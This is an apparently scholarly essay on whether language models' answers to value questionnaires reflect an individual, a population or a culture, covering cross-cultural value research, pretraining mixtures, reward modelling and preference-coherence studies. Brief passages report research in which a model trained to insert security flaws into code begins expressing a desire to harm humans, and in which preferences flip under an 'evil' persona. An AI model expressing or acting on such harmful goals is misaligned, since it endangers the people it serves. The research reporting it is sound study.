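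Centering cannot explain why particular values oppose each other in the same way among people and among country averages. It does force scores to trade off against each other at both levels, but the effect is small. If 19 equally variable scores must add up to zero, the average correlation between them is only −0.06.

### Tests that separate groups but not individuals

Outside value surveys, psychologists have found cases more like Hofstede's. In 2010, Jinkyung Na, Richard Nisbett and colleagues published a study of 235 Americans who took 20 tests. Ten were meant to measure whether people see themselves as independent of others or connected to them. The other ten tested cognitive style, which is analytic when someone focuses on separate objects and holistic when they focus on context and relationships. Earlier research had used such tests to compare Americans with East Asians, but this study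 compared lower-class and middle-class Americans.

The psychologist Ronald Fischer, who led the map comparison, reviewed the results in a 2012 blog post, *Are cultural differences (in psychological processes) reducible to individual differences?* The two classes differed significantly on four of the ten social tests and five of the ten cognitive ones, and seven of these nine differences were in the predicted direction. The combined tests also separated the classes. But among individuals, the correlations between tests that supposedly measured the same thing were close to zero. The researchers concluded that cultural differences are real and cannot be reduced to differences between individuals.

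Fischer accepted the numbers but disputed the conclusion. Correlations within groups and differences between group averages are statistically independent, so finding one without the other is unsurprising. He also doubted that the tests belonged together, since they covered things as different as happiness and how people see themselves. Wealth and education might shift each of these averages through a different process, in which case there would be several class differences with no single trait behind them.

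The study also compared only two groups, so any two tests on which their averages differ will correlate at exactly +1 or −1 between the groups, because a straight line always fits two points. The study could therefore show that the classes differ on some tests, but not that the tests form a coherent dimension among groups. Hofstede compared 53 countries, so his data could have shown that his dimensions were not coherent.

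*Culture and personality revisited*, a follow-up study of 233 Americans and 433 Japanese by Na, Grossmann and colleagues, suggested that independence and analytic thinking are loose bundles of attributes. The measures again correlated weakly, but each person's pattern of high and low scores stayed fairly stable over time. One person might consistently be independent in how she describes herself and attentive to context, while another shows the reverse pattern. This fits Hofstede's idea that a culture can show up differently in different people.

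However, the group differences may be less reliable than this explanation assumes. *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, a validation study of six such tests, found that none of them detected the expected difference between people of low and high socioeconomic status, and some differences were in the opposite direction. The study suggests that the tests may measure unrelated things that happen to look alike when researchers compare cultures.

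If Fischer is right that nothing in the arithmetic makes the structure among countries resemble the one among individuals, then the strong resemblance he found between the two maps of Schwartz's values is a fact about values that needs explaining. A simple explanation is that people and countries face similar conflicts between values. It's hard for a person to seek constant novelty and also keep every custom, and it may be just as hard for a school system or a legal code to encourage both.

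### How much do countries differ?

Values can be organized the same way among persons and among countries even if differences between countries account for very little of the variation. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much values differ between countries and how much people within a country agree. They used three datasets, each collected with a different values questionnaire, covering about 169,000 respondents: students and teachers from 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and took this to refute strong claims that culture determines values.

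Dülmer and colleagues report how much of the variation in each of their 21 items lies between countries. The share ranges from 2.8% for seeking adventure and risk to 14.4% for having a good time and "spoiling" oneself, and is 13% for wanting a strong state that protects its citizens. The average over all the items is about 8%, so roughly 92% of the variation lies among people in the same country.

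The 8% figure means that two randomly chosen people from different countries will differ on a typical item by only about 4% more than two from the same country. Most people also do not match their own country's average closely, because people's distances from that average are more than three times as large as the countries' distances from the overall average.

The 8% is a rough figure. A single answer contains a lot of noise, such as misreadings and passing moods, which counts as variation among individuals but mostly cancels out in a country's average, so a more reliable measure would give a larger share between countries. A worldwide sample would probably also show larger differences between countries, since these data come only from Europe and its neighbors. On the other hand, the ratings are uncentered, so some of the difference between countries may come from how people habitually use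 the scale.

### Is culture located in people?

Low shares like these seem to count against the idea of national culture, because if culture shapes people's values, we would expect compatriots to disagree less. Schwartz responded in 2014 by changing what the averages are supposed to represent. As Dülmer and colleagues describe his view, culture lies outside individuals and is a latent variable, which researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from its effects. It consists of the expectations and practices that people encounter in a society, for example in its schools, laws and customs. Schwartz therefore prefers to call culture the programmer of the mind, rather than its programming, as Hofstede had.

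When only a small share of the variance in values is between countries, this shows that culture is one of many influences on what a person values, not that cultures are weak or alike. Similarly, how many layers of clothing someone wears on a given day depends on taste, age and money, and people in the same city differ a lot. The average across the city still follows the temperature, because the personal differences cancel out. Most of the variation in clothing can be among residents of the same city even when the weather is harsh.

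This argument works only if the averages track something about societies, and some do. In 2008, countries that scored higher on embeddedness had more perceived corruption (a correlation of +0.79) and less human development (−0.69), as Schwartz's theory predicts. The merged autonomy score should have risen with development, but the correlation was only +0.16 and not significant, so Dülmer and colleagues doubted that this questionnaire measures cultural autonomy adequately.

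Dülmer and colleagues acknowledge that books, films, laws and religious texts express cultural values, but consider them less suitable for measuring a society's culture as a whole, because particular people or groups make them for particular audiences. On this view, a large collection of a country's writing is a less reliable guide to its culture than a questionnaire given to a representative sample. Language models learn from such writing, so their answers could differ from a country's survey average even if they reflected the writing perfectly.

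### Averages or distributions

Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, note that cross-cultural psychologists typically average the scores of comparable groups in each country and call the differences between these averages cultural differences. Witte and colleagues think this is the wrong way to summarize Schwartz's values. Averaging people's scores treats them like the items of a test, which we add up because they all measure the same thing. But values on opposite sides of the circle conflict, so two people from the same country may have opposite profiles. If half a country cares a lot about tradition and little about excitement, and the other half the reverse, the country's averages look the same as if everyone cared moderately about both.

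They propose to describe a culture by how many people of each kind it contains. For each of the ten values, they write down the ideal profile of someone who cares about it most. A stimulation type, for example, ranks the values like this:

- stimulation first
- its neighbors, hedonism and self-direction, tied for second and third
- achievement and universalism next, then power and benevolence
- security, conformity and tradition, on the far side of the circle, last

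They then correlate each person's ten scores with all ten ideal profiles and assign the person to the type with the highest correlation. If no correlation reaches 0.50, they leave the person unclassified.

The method shows differences that averages miss. Witte and colleagues applied it to about 92,000 people from 30 European countries, surveyed in 2012 and 2014. In Finland, 32% of people were universalism types, compared with 2% in Lithuania. Power types were rare everywhere, with the highest share, 1.9%, in Russia. The largest differences were in the unclassified group, which ranged from 18.7% in Sweden to 54% in Israel.

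Witte and colleagues' data on countries' values may contain only one dimension, which closely follows wealth and life expectancy. They argue that countries differ along two independent dimensions, alteration versus preservation and amenability versus dominance, and that these should replace Schwartz's seven orientations. But the countries' positions on the two dimensions correlate at −0.92, so the countries lie close to a single line, with Scandinavia, Iceland and Switzerland at one end and former communist countries at the other. Witte and colleagues also report that two dimensions did slightly worse than one in a test of how many the data support.

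Sorting people into types also has drawbacks. It treats someone who barely prefers universalism the same as someone devoted to it, and it leaves about a third of respondents without a type. But the point that very different populations can have the same average doesn't depend on this method.

*Cultural Normativity Index* (Vader, 2025) measures how close each person comes to their culture's average profile. Vader assumes that the members of a culture share its beliefs, values and personality traits to different degrees. Two countries with the same average profile could therefore differ in how many of their people resemble it.

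### The value circle within one person

Ingwer Borg, Anat Bardi and Schwartz asked in 2017 whether the value circle exists within persons or only across persons. Researchers usually find the circle by correlating values across many respondents. A positive correlation between security and power means that people who care more than others about security also tend to care more than others about power, but it does not mean that anyone rates the two about equally.

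People on average rate some neighboring values very differently. Among the respondents of Dülmer and colleagues, the items for security averaged 3.7 on a six-point scale and those for power 2.5. Self-direction also averaged 3.7, but its neighbor stimulation averaged 2.6. These gaps don't affect correlations, which depend only on how far each person is above or below the average on each value. So correlations across persons could produce a perfect circle even if the typical person's ratings rose and fell sharply from one value to the next around it.

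The ideal profiles of Witte and colleagues test whether the circle holds within individual people. Someone whose ratings fall steadily from their top value to the opposite side of the circle will closely match one of these profiles. About 65% of people in the 2012 survey and 70% in the 2014 survey reached the threshold of 0.50 for a match. Witte and colleagues describe the value preferences of the rest as diffuse and unsystematic.

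These percentages probably overstate how common the circle is. A person gets ten chances to match a profile, and ten random numbers would reach the threshold roughly a third of the time. If people either followed the circle closely or answered with no pattern, about half of them would have to follow it to produce these results. That estimate could be too low, because the questionnaire has only two or three items per value, and careless answers can hide a real pattern.

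We can apply this test to a single respondent, whereas the usual test needs a sample of respondents. When a language model fills in the questionnaire once, we get ten scores and can see whether they rise and fall around the circle. But we cannot tell from one profile whether security and power are correlated across respondents, and repeated runs help only if they count as different respondents.

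## How training combines the values of many people

Whether repeated runs of a language model count as different respondents depends partly on why its answers vary. A person who answers a question differently on two days may have changed her mind or misread the question. A model's answers can also vary because the people who wrote its training text disagreed.

### Pretraining as a mixture

When different sources would continue a text differently, the best prediction a model can learn in pretraining is a weighted average of what each would write:

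p(answer | context) = Σ p(source | context) · p(answer | source, context)

A source is any person or group whose writing has its own pattern. To find the average probability of an answer across sources, we multiply the probability that each source wrote the text so far by the probability that it would then give the answer, and add up the products. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives this average for equally weighted sources, assuming that the model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern. Real models only approximate it, and they need not store the sources separately.

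Suppose 70% of the relevant text comes from a group that agrees with some statement with probability 0.9, and 30% from a group that agrees with probability 0.2. The model's probability of agreeing is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities as they are, the model agrees 69% of the time. If it always gives its most likely answer, it agrees every time. So a model that always gives the same answer may still have learned from people who disagreed with each other.

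Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the sources. They tested the idea by training models on online chess games. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero. They attribute this to players making different mistakes, which the vote filters out. The same vote also removes minority opinions on questions about values.

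The weights depend on how much text each group wrote, not on how many people are in it. Someone who writes a thousand posts counts as much as a thousand people who write one each. Suppose the group that mostly agrees writes 70% of the text but makes up only 25% of the population. A survey that counts everyone once would find 38% agreement, while the model would give 69%. Developers also change the weights by filtering out some texts and repeating others.

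Even if training gave each person's values the right weight, the model would predict what people write, which differs from how they would answer a survey. People who are content with a law have little reason to post about it, and novelists write lines for characters they despise.

The context also affects the model's answer, because it is evidence about who is writing. If a prompt contains a phrase that is four times as common in the second group's texts as in the first's, the second group's weight rises from 30% to 63%, and the probability of agreement falls from 69% to 46%. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, found that a ChatGPT model's value scores shifted even in contexts unrelated to values. For example, when they put the questions in C++ code instead of a chat, the model's scores for benevolence, universalism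 and self-direction fell. They attribute such shifts to the many perspectives in the training texts.

Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers also become part of the context. Suppose the two groups agree with a second statement at the same rates as with the first, 0.9 and 0.2. A model that agreed with the first statement then agrees with the second 84% of the time, compared with 36% if it disagreed with the first. Its answers within a conversation are therefore correlated, somewhat like one person's answers.

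This pattern disappears if a researcher asks each question in a new conversation, as Kovač and colleagues did. The model then agrees with the second statement 69% of the time, whatever it answered to the first. This removes the correlation between items, as shuffling answers among the people of a country did. So a model could have learned how people's values go together, and a survey that asks one question at a time would not detect it.

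### What post-training does to the mixture

In a common form of post-training, developers reward some answers more than others while penalizing the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. When the penalty is β times a standard measure of the distance between the old and new probabilities (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), the best solution is:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp(r/β)

Here π_ref is the probability of an answer before this training, π is the probability afterwards, and *r* is the reward. The sign ∝ means we rescale the results to add up to 1. A smaller β lets the reward change the model more.

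If the model that agrees 69% of the time gets a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0 for disagreeing, with β = 0.5, the weight of agreeing becomes 0.69 × e² ≈ 5.10 and the weight of disagreeing stays at 0.31. The model then agrees with probability 5.10 / 5.41, or about 94%.

No mix of the two groups could produce this figure, because even the group that agrees more does so only 90% of the time. If we apply the formula to each group separately, the first group's weight rises from 70% to 87%, and its rate of agreement from 90% to over 98%. The second group's rate rises to 65%, although its real members agree 20% of the time. So the reward changes the groups' apparent opinions as well as their shares.

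This is a problem for anyone who reads a chatbot's answers as a poll of the people behind its training text. Working back from 94% to 69% requires knowing the reward and β, which outsiders usually don't know. The population reading is more plausible where both answers earn the same reward, since training would then leave the 69% unchanged. A model's answers may therefore preserve the disagreement among its sources on some survey items and not on others. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, value language models as measures of a culture's aggregate structure, but post-training alters the structure that a model reflects.

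### How many raters become one score

The reward often comes from human raters, who also disagree. Typically, a rater sees two responses and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each response *a* a score *u*(*a*), so that the scores predict the choices:

p(rater prefers *a* to *b*) = e^{u(a)} / (e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)})

The reward model receives the responses but not the identities of the people who rated them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the model's scores rank responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another response.

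For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often raters prefer the response in each row to the one in each column:

| | over A | over B | over C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The reward model ranks B first, then A, then C. No rater holds this ranking, and most raters prefer A to B. The result also depends on which responses the developers included. Without C, the reward model would rank A above B, even if no rater changed their opinion of either.

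Choices between two responses also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. So the chatbot learns to mention it less, which is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always determine the average benefit to users from such comparisons alone.

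Disagreement can still be detected in the data. The researchers also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, whereas an ordinary reward model predicts a single number. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when all raters judged helpfulness and 77% when all judged harmlessness, but only 53% when the data mixed the two kinds of judgment.

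### A character that developers write down

Developers also decide what character the model should have. Anthropic uses a constitution in training Claude, published in January 2026, that describes the values the company wants the model to hold, including honesty and care for others. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which the company revised several times in 2025, says that its assistant should not pursue its own agenda and should take an objective point of view by default.

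A model's high score for benevolence may come from the training text, from raters who liked kind responses, or from a company that asked for a caring assistant. A model that picks the middle of the scale on abortion may be following a policy of staying neutral on contested topics rather than expressing a moderate view.

If training based on documents that describe a single character works, the model's answers should resemble those of one person with settled views. But a company wrote those documents, and the model's value profile need not match that of any employee, rater or country.

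### Do coherent preferences show an individual?

One argument for treating a model as an individual is that its preferences are coherent. A person can rank outcomes from best to worst, while a crowd contains many conflicting rankings. By this argument, a model resembles a person if its choices fit one ranking.

The best-known evidence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 18 open and five proprietary models choose between pairs of them. They put each pair in both orders and asked most questions ten times. They then fitted a utility model that gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that:

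P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts the standardized difference into a probability. If one set of utilities predicts a model's choices well, those choices are close to a single noisy ranking.

The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, became rarer. In the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

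Majority preferences can cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose a third of voters rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that always gave its sources' majority answer could reproduce this cycle.

But a population's majority preferences don't always form cycles. The 60% and 40% of raters in the earlier example disagree, yet their majority preferences form the consistent ranking A, B, C. Even if every voter ranked three options at random, the majority preferences of a large electorate would form a cycle only about 9% of the time. Individuals can also have cyclic preferences, for instance when they judge options on several dimensions at once. So the number of cycles can't prove whether there is one individual or several.

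Post-training is another reason to expect coherence without an individual. A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single number, so its ranking of those responses cannot contain a cycle. Condorcet's three groups would give A, B and C the same Borda count, 0.5, which would turn their cycle into a three-way tie. This holds only for responses to the same prompt. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in a separate prompt, so a cycle could survive unless the model had learned to score outcomes in general. The models they list are all chat models, so their results cannot show how much of the coherence existed before post-training.

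### Later tests of coherence

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices shows much. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should not reject a better version of that outcome for the same alternative. A model passed a comparison if its preference for the outcome never fell as the versions became more desirable.

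On average, 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of these comparisons. Larger models did not clearly do better. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% and the larger standard GPT-5.4 passed 41.3%. Extended reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 sizes. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, topics people also disagree about. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in their training data.

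Their study also compares a model before and after post-training. The pretrained GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1% of the comparisons, against 79.5% for the post-trained model without extended reasoning. This gap may overstate how much coherence post-training creates, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the two models differently. For the post-trained model, they counted its choices over 20 trials. These counts are often the same for neighboring versions, and a tie counts as a pass. They scored the pretrained model from its internal probabilities, which would rarely tie, so tiny dips could make it fail. On a more forgiving measure of how closely the results follow a rising or falling curve, the two models scored almost the same, 0.964 and 0.957.

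The scoring may also overrate some models. A model that doesn't respond to the differences between versions gets a flat curve and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with extended reasoning, but its average curve was notably flat.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) supports Mazeika and colleagues' findings. In the study, 20 models from ten providers chose between tasks and then started on the chosen one. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The models also had similar preferences, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models' rankings of ten question types. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that the utilities of more capable models converge, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. If so, a model's coherent ranking may reflect what models have in common more than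 anything particular to that model.

A coherent ranking need not motivate a model either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and used them to predict 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred texts written for a high-ranked outcome to those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so they were able to improve. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than the preferences they state.

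The same model can also have different preferences in different roles. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) finds a direction in the internal activity of two models that predicts which tasks they prefer, and reports that its sign flips under an evil persona. A coherent set of preferences could therefore belong to the character a model is playing, and another character in the same model could rank things differently.

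### One ranking or several?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) directly tested whether one noisy ranking can explain a model's choices. If a model prefers A to B and B to C at least half the time each, a single ranking with independent noise implies that it prefers A to C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Together, the 60% and 40% groups of raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 100% of the time, and A to C only 60% of the time, which breaks this rule without producing a cycle. A model can therefore have almost no cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues found, and still combine several rankings.

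Chawla and colleagues had seven open models compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. Even with the prompt and the order of the options fixed, every model broke the rule on every task more often than noise could explain. The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five weighted rankings, which often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

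But in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture model reduced to essentially one ranking, yet the choices still violated the rule. Something other than multiple rankings must explain those violations, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish multiple rankings from noise that is correlated across items.

A model can produce several different rankings without having several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked 50 cities by population, it placed Denver third in some rankings and 41st in its main one. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of inconsistency. No single utility function could reproduce models' estimates of how much a person would pay for various items.

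Chawla and colleagues found three rankings in the human data on the moral dilemmas. One, which accounted for 59% of the comparisons, gave children and pregnant women priority over executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, gave priority to doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% followed neither pattern. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, had a single ranking, which correlated at 0.68 with the most common human ranking. By the coherence argument, Gemma resembles an individual here. But the same ranking could also come from a majority vote among people who disagree, or from a reward or a character that Gemma's developers chose.

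## Competing accounts of what a language model is

A researcher who compares a model's answers, such as Gemma's ranking, with human data has to assume something about where the answers come from. The literature contains at least five accounts of this. Some are compatible, but each suggests a different human comparison.

### One respondent

The simplest assumption is that a model resembles one participant in a study. Few researchers have argued for this, but Kovač and colleagues find the assumption, often unstated, in early studies that gave OpenAI's GPT-3 tests written for people. One 2022 study estimated GPT-3's personality and values, another gave it a questionnaire on "dark" personality traits, and others tested its creativity and decision-making.

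Marks and colleagues defend the assumption better by treating the respondent as the Assistant, a character, rather than the network that produces the character's lines. They argue that we can sensibly discuss what a character in a story believes and wants, even if it is risky to talk that way about the system that generates the story.

Their most striking evidence is that a model trained to put security flaws into code that should be safe also starts to express a desire to harm humans. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the code is essentially the same. A programmer who adds flaws on request seems obedient rather than malicious. The model seems to pick up the character of someone who would write the training examples, along with the other traits such a person would usually have.

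But this evidence also fits a model with several characters. Marks and colleagues themselves say that training makes some hypotheses about the Assistant more likely and others less likely. If several hypotheses remain likely, the model is more like a group of similar people than like one person.

The main objection is that the respondent doesn't stay the same. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default Assistant persona to a direction in models' internal activity and finds that a model's position along it is "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting and some natural conversations can push the model away from that persona. Models also contradict themselves in ways that people rarely do. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologized and said it was true.

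Marks and colleagues reply that in such cases the model is trying to play the Assistant and failing, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. That is plausible for arithmetic, where we can recognize a mistake, but we have no such check for values. If a model rates tradition 2 in one conversation and 5 in another, we can't tell which rating is the character's and which is the model's mistake in playing it, unless the developer has written down what the character thinks of tradition.

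Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. If it isn't, a questionnaire could describe the character correctly and still miss some of what drives the system's behavior.

### A population or a superposition

In 2022, Jacob Andreas proposed that a language model is a model of the various agents connected with a text, such as its likely writer, rather than an agent itself. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described models as role-playing a character suited to the context. Kovač and colleagues class both ideas as versions of "LLM as a population" and propose a broader one, in which a model is a superposition of perspectives. A perspective need not belong to a person or a character, since an automatically generated log file has one, and so does code written by thousands of people.

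They borrow the term from quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a superposition of states until a measurement leaves it in one of them. A prompt similarly brings out one perspective, and they argue that nobody can use a model without bringing one out.

This makes a superposition quite different from a population. The number of religious people in Norway doesn't depend on how a pollster words a question. A model's perspectives have no such fixed shares, because the question helps determine which one the model expresses. The default profile would then be the profile for one particular prompt, and no more the model's own than the profile from any other prompt.

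This account fits the fact that pretraining mixes text by many writers, and Kovač and colleagues' finding that irrelevant changes of context shift a model's value scores. The argument against it is that post-training may have made one character so much more likely than the rest that the other perspectives hardly matter. GPT-4o gave ten identical answers about homosexuality, which looks more like one character than many.

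Kovač and colleagues point out that post-training also draws on many people, since the ratings come from people with different backgrounds. This doesn't answer the objection, because a reward model turns those ratings into a single score. A better reply is that ten identical answers to one prompt only show which perspective that prompt brings out. If so, however, repeated runs of a prompt don't sample a population, and a researcher who varies the prompts to get more variety is deciding who belongs to it.

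### A cultural and social technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think it is a mistake to look for a respondent at all. Their paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compares models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use information that others have gathered, and to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense and reorganize that information.

Farrell and colleagues see a language model as a lossy summary of the text it learned from, much as a market price is a lossy summary of what many buyers and sellers want and know. Nobody can work back from the price of bread to what each buyer would have paid, and it would be odd to ask whether that price is the opinion of a person or of a country. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the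 model's answers. Farrell and colleagues regard the chatbot's personality as a storytelling device, and call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

Such summaries are better for some people than for others. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi explain that training a statistical model to perform well on average makes it less accurate in rare situations. The model then does worse for groups with little text in the training data, possibly with no sign that it is doing so. A value profile could therefore summarize some groups well and others badly, with no visible difference in the answers.

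Guilbeault and colleagues accept that models are a technology and not humanlike minds, and they want to use models to measure the overall structure of a culture. They admit that these commitments are in tension, because a model used to measure a culture is also a new influence on it. If people adopt views they read in chatbots' answers, a later match between a model and a population may be partly due to the model's influence.

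Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the library comparison against the objection that models, unlike libraries, produce sentences nobody has written before. They argue that much of what models write gets its meaning from human text. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no beliefs about him, because the copy traces back to a writer who did. Similarly, a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with a random one could print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words and structure come from human text.

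Their second example is harder to explain that way. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a name for that person, and state true facts about them. The model described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed. This is recognizably Robespierre, but probably no text had ever used that name for him, so the name can't have borrowed its reference. The obvious explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre.

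Whether we should take that explanation literally depends on what an intention is. Interpretationism is the view that to believe, want or intend something is just to behave in ways we can explain well by assuming a rational agent with those states. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat such cases as evidence that models have these states, though they don't try to prove interpretationism itself.

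Defenders of the library view could attribute the intention to a human who rated the model's answers, built the model, wrote the prompt, or reads the result. Lederman and Mahowald doubt the first three options because they expect the same behavior from a model that had no human feedback, was built for another purpose, or received its prompt by chance. They find the reader more promising. But a reader could also understand a sentence that the wind happened to blow into the sand, so defenders would have to explain why the model's sentence has a meaning and the one in the sand does not.

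Even if Lederman and Mahowald are right, an intention to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" may last only one conversation, whereas values in Schwartz's sense are goals that hold across situations. The example is evidence against treating models as mere libraries, but it gives little reason to think a model has a stable value profile.

### Why a culture is not a large person, and a corpus is not a culture

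Even if a model summarizes the writing of many people, calling its profile a culture's profile involves two mistakes, one about cultures and one about text.

Chiu, Gelfand and colleagues, in *Intersubjective Culture* (2010), distinguish three places where culture exists: in public things such as institutions, in individuals' own values, and in what people believe others in their country value. The last two can differ. In one survey, most Japanese respondents expected other Japanese to hold interdependent values more strongly than independent ones, but described their own ideal self as more independent.

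In an extreme case, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but wrongly assume that most others accept it. A person who constantly acted against her own wishes because she was mistaken about them would be very strange, but a group can do the equivalent even when all its members are behaving normally. In a traditional rice-growing village, for instance, someone who angers the neighbors may lose access to the irrigation channels, so everyone has a reason to hide their success, including people who would love to show it off.

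The rules people live under can also change what they take to be normal. Toshio Yamagishi and Naoto Suzuki had Japanese participants play a trading game in small groups. Groups that could exchange information about players' reputations developed a shared outlook that favored interdependence, while groups that couldn't developed one that favored independence. All the players were Japanese, so the difference came from the rules of the game. Adding up individuals' values would leave out such rules.

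A text corpus can include descriptions of social sanctions, such as villagers cutting off a boastful neighbor's water, but not the sanctions themselves. It also contains only what someone wrote down. Shalizi (2025) notes that culture always passes from mind to mind through some external form, and his examples include spoken words, hand-made models, interpretive dances and physical demonstrations of practices.

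People's choice of what to write about also depends on what their readers already know. Chiu and colleagues cite a study of online baseball discussions in which people mentioned familiar players more often than lesser-known ones, regardless of how well they played.

### Machine culture

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, propose that models have a "machine culture" that copies neither their developers' culture nor that of the people whose language they are using. They compared American models (GPT-4o and the image generator DALL-E 3) with Chinese ones (ERNIE 4.5 and iRAG-1.0) on eight tasks, using English and Chinese prompts and 100 runs per condition. The tasks measured styles of thinking and feeling that differ between North Americans and East Asians, and did not include a value questionnaire.

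Many results didn't fit either culture. When asked which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, East Asians tend to choose the seagull and the sky, which are related, while Americans tend to choose the two animals. GPT-4o chose related pairs more often than ERNIE did, and ERNIE chose them more often in English than in Chinese.

In other tasks, scores that normally trade off against each other rose together. ERNIE rated both individual and collective explanations of a worker's lateness higher than GPT-4o did. When prompted in English, it also gave calm positive feelings the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training that produces a relentlessly positive "service persona", but they didn't test the models before post-training.

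The rising scores may reflect a tendency to rate everything highly, which raises scores on both of two opposites. Schwartz centers value scores to correct for this. ERNIE rated individual explanations 1.58 points higher than collective ones (4.75 versus 3.17), while GPT-4o rated them 1.86 points higher (4.67 versus 2.81). Relative to its own ratings, ERNIE therefore leaned less toward individual explanations than GPT-4o did, as we would expect of East Asians compared with North Americans.

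Inconsistency between tasks doesn't clearly set models apart from people either. Na and colleagues found that people's scores on different tests of thinking style barely correlate, so a typical person would also look "Eastern" on some tests and "Western" on others. Hu and colleagues contrast how a model draws a scene with how it describes one, but they used DALL-E 3 for the drawings and GPT-4o for the descriptions, so they are comparing two different systems.

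These objections don't undermine the seagull result, since a habit of giving high ratings can't affect a choice between pairs. Hu and colleagues could also reply that they never claimed models have a psychology. They define machine culture as regularities in output that arise from training and use, without beliefs or values behind them. But they looked only at contrasts between North Americans and East Asians, in a handful of models, so their results can't establish that a model matches no human group.

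### An informant

Anthropologists often learn about a community from informants, who describe what people there think and do. A model might likewise answer a value survey by reporting what people commonly believe instead of giving its own view. This account draws on Chiu and colleagues' third kind of culture, the values that people think others hold.

Those perceived values can differ a lot from personal ones. Chiu and colleagues report that Poles and Americans personally endorse individualist and collectivist values to the same extent, but Poles expect other Poles to be more collectivist than individualist, and Americans expect the reverse of other Americans. A model that had learned what Poles and Americans say about their compatriots would show a clear difference between the two countries, and would look wrong when compared with a survey of personal values.

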